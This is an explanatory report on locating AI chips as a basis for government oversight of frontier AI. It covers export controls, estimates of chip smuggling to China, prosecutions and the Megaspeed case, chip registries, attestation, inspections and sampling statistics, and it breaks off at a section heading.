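# Tracking AI chips and where they are, as a basis for government oversight of frontier AI

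## Why governments want to know where AI chips are

AI chip tracking is how a government, or a company acting for one, finds out where the specialized processors used for artificial intelligence are and who holds them. Methods include registers of serial numbers, inspections, software that times a chip's replies over the internet, and satellite photographs of data centers. The United States, whose firms design most of these chips, wants to track them mainly because it restricts their sale to China and smugglers sell them there anyway. Many researchers have the larger purpose of overseeing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems of the day. Building these systems takes a very large number of chips, so a government that knows where the chips are knows roughly where that work can happen.

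### Chips, compute and training

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, first developed for drawing images). Google and Amazon design their own, and China's Huawei sells a line called Ascend. All of them do many simple arithmetic operations at once. One such operation is a FLOP, and "compute" means either the capacity to perform these operations or the number performed. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of an Nvidia H100.

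A model is a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it, measuring how far off its output is, and adjusting the numbers slightly, an enormous number of times. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need some 3,000 years to reach that threshold. A hundred thousand chips would need about twelve days, or longer in practice, because no real training run keeps every chip at its peak.

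Developers train frontier models on many chips joined together. A data center holds rows of servers, each with several chips, linked by a very fast network. Each chip works on its share of the calculation, and the chips exchange results before the next step begins, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical frontier training cluster at more than 100,000 H100s, and the growth of compute in the largest training runs at more than fourfold a year over the past decade. The leading data centers of mid-2024 held about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that xAI's Colossus 2 would hold 1.4 million in 2026.

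Unlike training, running a finished model (inference) leaves the numbers inside it fixed, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. A modest group of chips can therefore serve one copy of a model, but a popular product needs many copies, so the total can be very large. This complicates oversight because the same chips can do both jobs, and nothing about an H100 marks it as a training chip. Epoch AI defines an AI data center by its buildings, operator and hardware, and notes that such a site may experiment on, train or deploy models.

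### From the designer to the remote user

Nvidia designs its chips and sends the design files to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer whose factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A server maker such as Dell or Super Micro builds the finished chips into servers. A server may go straight to a large cloud company, or to a distributor, who sells it to a reseller, who sells it to the final user.

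The view gets worse with each sale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who gave two reasons why smuggling is easy. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American police have little chance to notice when a shipment goes astray. And the designer often does not sell to the end user, so every extra transaction is another opening for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user other than the authorized one. (One estimate that Tavenner cites puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000.)

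The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and occasional checks abroad. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Reuters found that US authorities have sometimes resorted to hiding tracking devices in shipments they thought risky, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) describes. This can catch a particular smuggler, but it doesn't show where all the chips are.

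Even when a chip is delivered to its declared location, a government may not know who is using it, because the owner can rent it out. Remote access, which means using a chip over a network without possessing it, is standard practice in this industry. Some companies, called neoclouds, do little besides rent out AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. For example, Epoch AI's records list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceXAI.

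Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a government can ask those five what they hold. The remaining 29% is harder to track. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would leave over four million with other owners. Many of those owners are also well known, but a small part of those four million would be enough for a frontier training run.

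### The argument for chips as a point of oversight

The idea that governments might oversee AI through its hardware is older than ChatGPT. Tim Hwang wrote about the importance of compute in 2018, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) credits him as among the first to do so. Most later work starts from the 2024 paper's version of the argument, which compares chips with the other inputs to AI development. Anyone who has a copy of a dataset, algorithm or trained model can make another at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object, so only one buyer can have it at a time, and a seller can refuse to hand it over.

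Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a practical target for regulation. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that people can be prevented from getting them. Compute is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips, multiply by their speed, and get an upper limit on how much calculation their owner could do in a month. And the supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating design, fabrication and the machines that fabrication requires. O'Gara and colleagues add that rules for high-end data-center AI chips need hardly affect phones, cars or washing machines, because these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

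The strongest part of this argument is probably that chip production is concentrated. A regulator could not follow the output of a thousand factories, but one who starts with TSMC has only a short list to follow. The claim that chips are easy to count is weaker than it sounds. Chips are easy to count in person, but Epoch AI has to estimate even how many the main designers have sold, mostly because the companies do not disclose exact numbers.

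A government could also look for data centers instead of tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think both deserve attention but expect chips to be the more reliable target. A hidden data center may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, so a search for a single large building could miss the project. But the chips for all those sites still come from the same few factories. They therefore propose locating chips at a known starting point, such as the factory, and tracking them from there.

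Sastry and colleagues themselves list several objections to relying on chips for oversight. Better algorithms and hardware make a given capability cheaper to reach, some dangerous specialized models need little compute, and controls give people a reason to evade them. They also warn that oversight could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets, and give too much power to whoever runs the system. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, arguing that clever algorithms, patchy enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented."

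This objection is stronger against denying people chips than against tracking where chips are. Denial fails to the extent that the other side gets chips elsewhere or learns to do without them. Knowing where most chips are stays useful as long as the most capable systems still need a great many of them, even if a small data center can reproduce last year's capabilities. But that knowledge loses value over time if nobody adjusts for efficiency gains, because the number of chips that should concern a regulator keeps falling.

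### Export controls, and a different job

Nearly all the practical pressure to locate chips has come from US export controls, the legal limits on sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers. In October 2022 BIS began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that Nvidia then sold China versions with slower links between chips, BIS restricted those in 2023, and Nvidia released another model, the H20. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS then loosened its controls on China, approving H20 sales in August 2025 and opening the faster H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's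 *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) discusses the H200 change alongside a 25% tariff on such chips. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, summarized in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), tightened controls again. It requires a license to supply chips to data centers anywhere that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, and it adds license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

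Enforcing export controls is a narrower job than overseeing frontier AI. An export officer wants to know whether a chip has gone to a place or a buyer that the license does not cover, so one diverted server with eight chips is a violation, while a lawful cluster of half a million chips in Texas is outside the officer's remit. Somebody overseeing frontier development would care a great deal about the Texas cluster, whoever owns it, and very little about the eight chips. Export enforcement also mostly faces smugglers who want to make money, whereas Scher and Thiergart design their methods for an agreement between governments, where the party trying to cheat may be a state with a state's resources.

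Enforcing export controls and verifying an international agreement on AI would use some of the same tools. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to carry or be covered by a means of detecting diversion. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar (2026) argues that export enforcement is a chance to test methods that a future international agreement would need.

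### Where, whose, who and what for

Avellar distinguishes between checks on a chip's location, its user and its use. Ownership should be treated separately too, because users often rent chips. That gives four questions: where a chip is, who owns it, who uses it, and what for.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in a Singapore server, for example, could be running regional cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. An on-site inspection or a timing test over the internet can help establish that the chip is in Singapore, but neither will reveal who owns it. Identifying the owner requires sales records or a registry, and these may lead to a shell company. The owner's customer files, if accurate, name whoever rents the chip.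 To learn whether that customer is training a new model or answering questions with an old one, somebody has to examine the computation itself or the traces it leaves.

Knowing a chip's location can still be useful, although the criticism in Tech Policy Press is right that location leaves some questions unanswered. If a chip licensed for Singapore is found in Shenzhen, that alone is enough reason to investigate.

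Public information is most limited on how AI chips are used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five frontier developers use, but its figure for each developer combines research, training and inference.

### How a chip identifies itself

Anyone checking a chip's location remotely must first know that the reply comes from the right chip. The check therefore uses a secret key, a very long random number inside the chip that is supposed never to leave it. The chip's maker can give the matching public key to anyone.

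The chip can sign a message by calculating a digital signature, another long number, from the message and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot use it to work out the secret key or sign a different message.

In attestation, a chip proves its identity by signing a message with its private key. A checker sends the chip an unpredictable message, usually a random number, and tests the signature it returns against the public key on file for that serial number. The message has to be new each time, or a cheat could record one valid reply and keep reusing it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares the procedure to the way mobile networks recognize phones. A phone transmits its unique identification number when it joins a network, and the network can refuse it if the number is on a list of stolen phones. Unlike the phone,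 which sends the number itself, the chip sends only signatures and never its private key.

A valid signature shows that something holding that chip's secret key answered the message. It doesn't show where the chip is, so the remote methods also measure how long the answer took to arrive. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security issue for remote checks of this kind, because someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. For example, a small computer with a copy of the key could sit in an approved data center and sign every message on time while the chip was used in another country.

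## How many chips are unaccounted for

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers moved about 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.09 million. Many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, and Epoch AI converts the total to 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, so smugglers may well have supplied more than legal importers did.

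Nobody counted these chips as they crossed the border, so Epoch AI estimated the number from indictments and newspaper investigations, then added an allowance for undetected smuggling. Most of the allegations in these sources have not been tested in court. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after October 2023, when the United States tightened its export controls. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study, found smuggling only on a limited scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also judged the volume to be fairly low in late 2023 but expected larger operations to follow. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee says that industry sources told him of large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters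 at The Information interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

### The court cases

The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Most of that value comes from one case, in which prosecutors in New York charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, worked for the Californian server maker Super Micro. The third man, Ting-Wei Sun, was an outside broker.

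Prosecutors say that a pass-through company ordered the servers, hiding the real customers, and that brokers sent most of the servers on to China. They also allege that the defendants misled Super Micro about the destinations and set out dummy servers for inspections after the real ones had gone. Super Micro says that it is cooperating with the investigation and that the alleged conduct broke its own rules.

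A second indictment, unsealed on December 8, added Shuwei Shao as a defendant. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of coordinating shipments to China and using his own companies as a front. He runs a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors say has ties to the Chinese military. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives.

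Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that nothing happened, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Epoch AI points out that the March indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there, all from April and May 2025. Other passages of the indictment imply that at least half of the total arrived.

The remaining cases are much smaller. In a Florida case, the Department of Justice alleges that at least four people shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and says agents stopped two later shipments.

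None of the group had applied for an export license. A plea deal in a Texas case against a company called Hao Global supports the figure of 1,776 H100s, about 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of public allegations. The Department of Justice says one defendant was awaiting sentencing in January 2026 and two more were in custody. It adds that a criminal complaint is an accusation and not evidence, a caution that applies to most of the numbers in this field.

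### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The difference of about 50,000 is the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's list.

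A gap like this is weaker evidence than a chip found in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, so some of the 50,000 may have been in storage. But he also said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks, and that Nvidia got the impression "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips went to China.

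Megaspeed's early history gave some reason for suspicion. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts it, drawing on New York Times reporting. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later a newly formed Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. At the time it had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Because it was Singaporean on paper, suppliers could ship to it without a license.

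The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person that month. McGuire writes that the company reportedly kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers, which suggests that a chip designer can't police its market just by refusing to sell.

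The December indictment contains the US government's most definite allegation so far. According to Gulf News, prosecutors allege that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud provider while helping move Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed, which is not one of the three defendants, has said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal investigation.

### What Nvidia has acknowledged

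In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) compares this with Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

Several newspapers reported on the Chinese market for smuggled chips in 2024, well before the denial. As recently as December 1, 2026, Huang went into a closed interview with House members with a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang accepted under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had gone to China (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*).

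Huang still says that Nvidia complied with the law, never knowingly diverted anything, and has found no proof against Megaspeed. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

His testimony removes the main public denial that smuggling occurs, but it does not help estimate the amount. McGuire considers the number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings could have established, and Huang gave no figure. A summary by the House committee's Republican majority says he could not recall or did not know even how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

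Nvidia's accounts suggest that its sales figures would not settle the matter anyway. Caro writes that in Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, customers with billing addresses in Singapore provided $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices. This is lawful and common, but it makes billing addresses a poor guide to where the chips are. Congress is now considering bills that would require exporters to know more about where their chips are.

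### From known cases to a total

An analyst can estimate the total number of smuggled chips by dividing the number found by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. For example, if investigators have found 50,000 smuggled chips and detect half of all smuggling, the total is 100,000. If they detect only 10%, the total is 500,000. Both estimates rest on the same evidence and differ only in how much smuggling the analyst assumes went undetected.

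Epoch AI's list of public allegations covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two unproven cases make up nearly 90% of the H100-equivalent total: Super Micro, with 141,000, and Megaspeed, with 111,000. These cases may overlap. Epoch AI listed them separately in April because Megaspeed's suppliers seemed to be Nvidia and another server maker, but prosecutors have since alleged that some of the diverted Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers. The list could count as many as 50,000 chips twice.

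Epoch AI first discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, along with between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, and it subtracts about another fifth for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle value at each step leaves roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and reporters have detected a quarter of all diversion, which implies a total of 600,000. The full model uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating this calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input, and gives a median of 530,000.

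At a detection rate of 10%, the same simple calculation gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and at 80% it gives about 190,000. Epoch AI's 90% range for this part of the model is almost identical, at 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes past shipments.

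The analogy to tax enforcement is loose. A tax authority can demand records from any taxpayer, while an American agent cannot search a warehouse in Shenzhen, which suggests a lower detection rate and a higher total. But a scheme worth $2.5 billion is harder to hide than a small one. If the detection rate is 25%, the undetected trade is three times the size of the detected trade, which would require several more unnoticed operations on the scale of Super Micro or a very large number of small ones. Either is possible, but having to assume one of them is a good reason not to treat the median as a count.

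Epoch AI also makes a second estimate, based on dealers in China. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise them and talk to reporters. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops, one of which described an order of 2,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that there were 38 to 150 dealers that year and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and it multiplies the two. After similar steps for 2025 and an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, it arrives at 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

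Averaging the two simulations produces the headline figure of 660,000 and a narrower range than either gives alone. The narrower range is justified if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but both use some of the same newspaper investigations.

Other researchers have reached similar totals. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 for the same year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

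CNAS (2025) also counted advertisements, finding 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged around 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards. These figures imply that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can exaggerate their stock, and two dealers can advertise the same chips.

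### Customs records and contracts

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or dealers. When one country sells to another, both should record the sale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by its Super Micro figures, this would be around 100,000 chips smuggled through Malaysia. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port without formally entering the country, so the gap supports the larger estimates but doesn't prove them.

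*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study from the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, looks for individual transactions in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. It traces three pathways. The first is direct purchase. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million within larger contracts. The second is transshipment. Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The third is opaque ownership. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

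The purchases and shipments together come to about $15 million, less than 1% of the sum in the Super Micro case. Kondi counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and says the findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings are better evidence than the models that particular chips reached particular buyers, but much worse evidence of the total.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

The largest reported stockpile is about 600,000 Nvidia H200s that were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. AsiaOne carried the story as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This is not a smuggling case. The United States allows Nvidia to sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, but the Chinese government has held up large imports because it does not want the country to rely more heavily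 on American technology.

An H200 performs arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so this stock would provide nearly as much compute as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If the chips enter the mainland and go to the approved buyers, China's AI compute will rise sharply without anyone breaking American law.

Some of the chips have already moved. One person told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Three people said that small quantities had traveled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no figures. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government and the Chinese ministries did not respond to Reuters. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, so anyone holding chips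 in Hong Kong has a strong reason not to wait for Beijing's permission.

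## Chip registries and the inspections that test them

Estimates of smuggling vary so much partly because the US government has no list of where AI chips are supposed to be. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) describes this as a primary problem for enforcement. An inspector who finds 3,000 chips in a Malaysian data center can't tell whether any are missing without knowing how many should be there. A chip registry, which records each AI chip's identity, owner and site from manufacture to destruction, would supply that number.

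### What goes into a registry

The record would start at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a serial number. If the chip supports attestation, the designer would also record its public key so that an inspector could later check the chip's signature.

Each later sale or move would produce a new registry entry. When Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, Nvidia would report the sale and the server maker would confirm that the chips arrived. The distributor, the reseller and the final customer would do the same. Requiring reports from both sides would make lying harder, because a seller who invents a customer must also invent the customer's reports. An owner who moves chips to another building would report the new site. When an owner scraps a chip, a recycler would certify its destruction and close the chip's record.

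CNAS proposed that BIS collect this information as a condition of export licenses that it would normally approve, as it already does for some high-performance computers. Owners would have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. CNAS thought a pilot with a few inspections might cost less than $1 million.

Some of the necessary records already exist. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and license applications include the quantity and the end user. But as Avellar points out, these records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. If a company bought 10,000 chips over three years and sold 4,000 of them, the export filings would still show 10,000. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but Data Center Validated End Users, companies that BIS has approved in advance, must keep them and report twice a year.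 Avellar suggests that BIS could extend that duty to others.

The newest export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies headquartered in the United States from its new license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil if they meet reporting requirements. Regulators could also build a registry from conditions like these, adding one group of owners at a time.

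BIS is the obvious body to run a registry of American exports, since it already receives the filings and can punish people who lie in them. Nvidia could run one for its own chips, but it loses track of many of them when distributors resell them, and it earns money from the customers it would be checking. Avellar would give much of the checking to private auditors accredited by BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet. A registry covering several countries' chips would probably need an international operator.

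Whoever runs a chip registry would have to restrict who can read it. A complete registry would show how much compute every company has and in which buildings. Competitors would like to know that, and a hostile military could use it as a list of targets. The government already restricts export filings in this way, letting BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers read them but keeping them from the public for commercial and security reasons. The registry's operator could still let anyone ask whether a serial number is on a list of missing chips, so that a buyer of used servers could check before paying.

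### Counting what is missing

With a registry in place, a regulator can do a simple subtraction:

*chips made − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed = chips unaccounted for*

Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000,000 chips, owners declare 960,000 of them at named sites, and recyclers have certified that 15,000 were destroyed. That leaves 25,000 chips unaccounted for, which is 2.5% of production and about a quarter of the number in a typical frontier training cluster.

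Some of these 25,000 chips may be on ships, and others may be broken with the paperwork still pending, so the figure is not a count of smuggled chips. Some of Megaspeed's missing GPUs may also have been in storage. If Megaspeed had been required to register its warehouses as sites, an inspector could have gone to the right one and looked for the missing GPUs' serial numbers.

How long each chip has been missing is more informative than the total number missing. A chip that was on a ship in March should be at a declared site by June. If the regulator finds the same 5,000 serial numbers unaccounted for a year later, shipping delays are no longer a plausible explanation.

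Careful cheating would not show up in the remainder. An owner who secretly sells 5,000 chips to a smuggler can keep declaring them at the old address, so they are still counted among the 960,000 and the remainder stays at 25,000. A false certificate could also hide them among the 15,000 destroyed chips. The accounting rule can therefore reveal gaps and careless reporting, but detecting a lie requires someone to inspect the chips that are supposedly in place.

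### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for uranium and plutonium in much the same way. It takes the amount a plant held at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the amount measured at the end. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for."

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Plants handle much of their nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has an error, so even an honestly run plant's books will rarely balance exactly. Chips are separate items that can be individually identified, so an honestly kept registry could in principle account for every one. Small losses also matter less for chips. The IAEA's benchmark for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, while an overseer of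 frontier AI could tolerate the loss of a few hundred chips.

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage over chip inspectors in other respects. Instruments can detect radiation from uranium and plutonium, but a boxed chip emits nothing distinctive. Most countries have signed agreements to admit IAEA inspectors, whereas BIS has no general right to enter data centers abroad.

According to Avellar, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program partly because it relied at the time on inspecting facilities one by one. It later moved to judging each state's nuclear capabilities as a whole, using a broad range of information. Inspections based on a chip registry would similarly miss a secret data center full of unregistered chips, because inspectors wouldn't know to go there.

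### What happens at an inspection

A site is first chosen for inspection, either at random from the registry or because something about the owner looks suspicious. In Avellar's procedure, the company then hands over its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors pick a random sample of chips from the list, find them, and compare their serial numbers with those reported to BIS. They also examine the company's inventory database, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and record any discrepancies.

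The Super Micro case suggests that inspectors need to do more than read labels. According to prosecutors, the dummy servers carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar therefore advises inspectors to check people's credentials against the names given in advance, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and make sure the equipment works.

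Attestation is a stronger test than checking serial numbers, because a replica with a serial number sticker can't produce the right signature. Attesting every chip would take a long time, so Avellar suggests screening by serial number first and using attestation for confirmation. In-person attestation also guards against stolen keys, since an inspector who connects directly to the server can see which device is producing the signature.

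An inspection shows where chips were on one day. To cover the following months, inspectors could put seals on the racks or leave cameras behind. A seal is a tag or wire that nobody can remove and replace without visible damage, so on the next visit the inspector can check the seals instead of recounting the chips. The IAEA already uses cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For data centers, Avellar recommends placing each camera within view of another, so that anyone who interferes with one is recorded by the other. Laser scanners could also set a virtual boundary around the racks and detect unauthorized movement.

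None of these devices would stop a determined owner from taking the chips. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this is acceptable, and that the right standard is the one the IAEA uses, which is evidence of tampering rather than absolute protection against it. That seems reasonable where the owner would lose something by getting caught. But seals are harder to use in a data center than in a store of nuclear fuel, because technicians open racks to replace failed parts. Each opening needs a logged explanation, and someone has to judge whether the explanation is believable.

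### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a fraction *p* of the registered chips are missing, and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing, each check has a 1 − *p* chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 300, the chance of finding nothing wrong is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding a gap. With 100 checks, that chance is about 63%.

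The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage loss hardly depends on the total stock of chips. Three hundred checks detect a 1% loss about as well among ten million chips as among one million. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 chips, enough for a frontier cluster. A regulator who wants to detect a fixed number of missing chips therefore needs more checks as the stock grows.

CNAS calculated that 229 checks would give a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips had gone missing from a stock of one million. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. Detecting the same loss from a stock of ten million would take around 5,000 checks a year.

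Random checks are unlikely to catch small thefts. If one server with eight chips goes missing out of 960,000 registered chips, 300 random checks have about a 1-in-400 chance of detecting the loss. Random sampling is thus much better suited to overseeing frontier AI than to enforcing export controls.

The formula also assumes that the inspector always recognizes a missing chip. If replicas fool inspectors half the time, the chance of detecting a 1% loss with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Errors in the registry can also cause false alarms. If one entry in 500 is out of date for innocent reasons, 300 checks have a 45% chance of finding at least one chip missing from its registered location. A single missing chip is therefore a reason to ask questions, but a regulator needs to know the normal error rate before treating it as anything more.

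A random sample of 300 chips could be spread over 300 buildings, which would be expensive to visit. Checking many chips at a few sites is much cheaper, but it can miss diversion because smugglers don't take chips evenly from every site. Suppose there are 1,000 sites and all the diversion happens at ten of them. An inspector who visits ten sites at random has only about a 10% chance of reaching any of those ten, even if the inspector checks every chip at each site visited. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 260 visits. CNAS would avoid most of the travel by having owners mail single chips to American offices.

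Inspectors can also improve their odds of catching smugglers by concentrating on risky buyers. CNAS recommends this, along with fewer checks on trusted cloud companies and an exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as those purchases remain a small part of the market. The exemption would save a lot of work but give smugglers a reason to split up their orders.

### Why short notice matters

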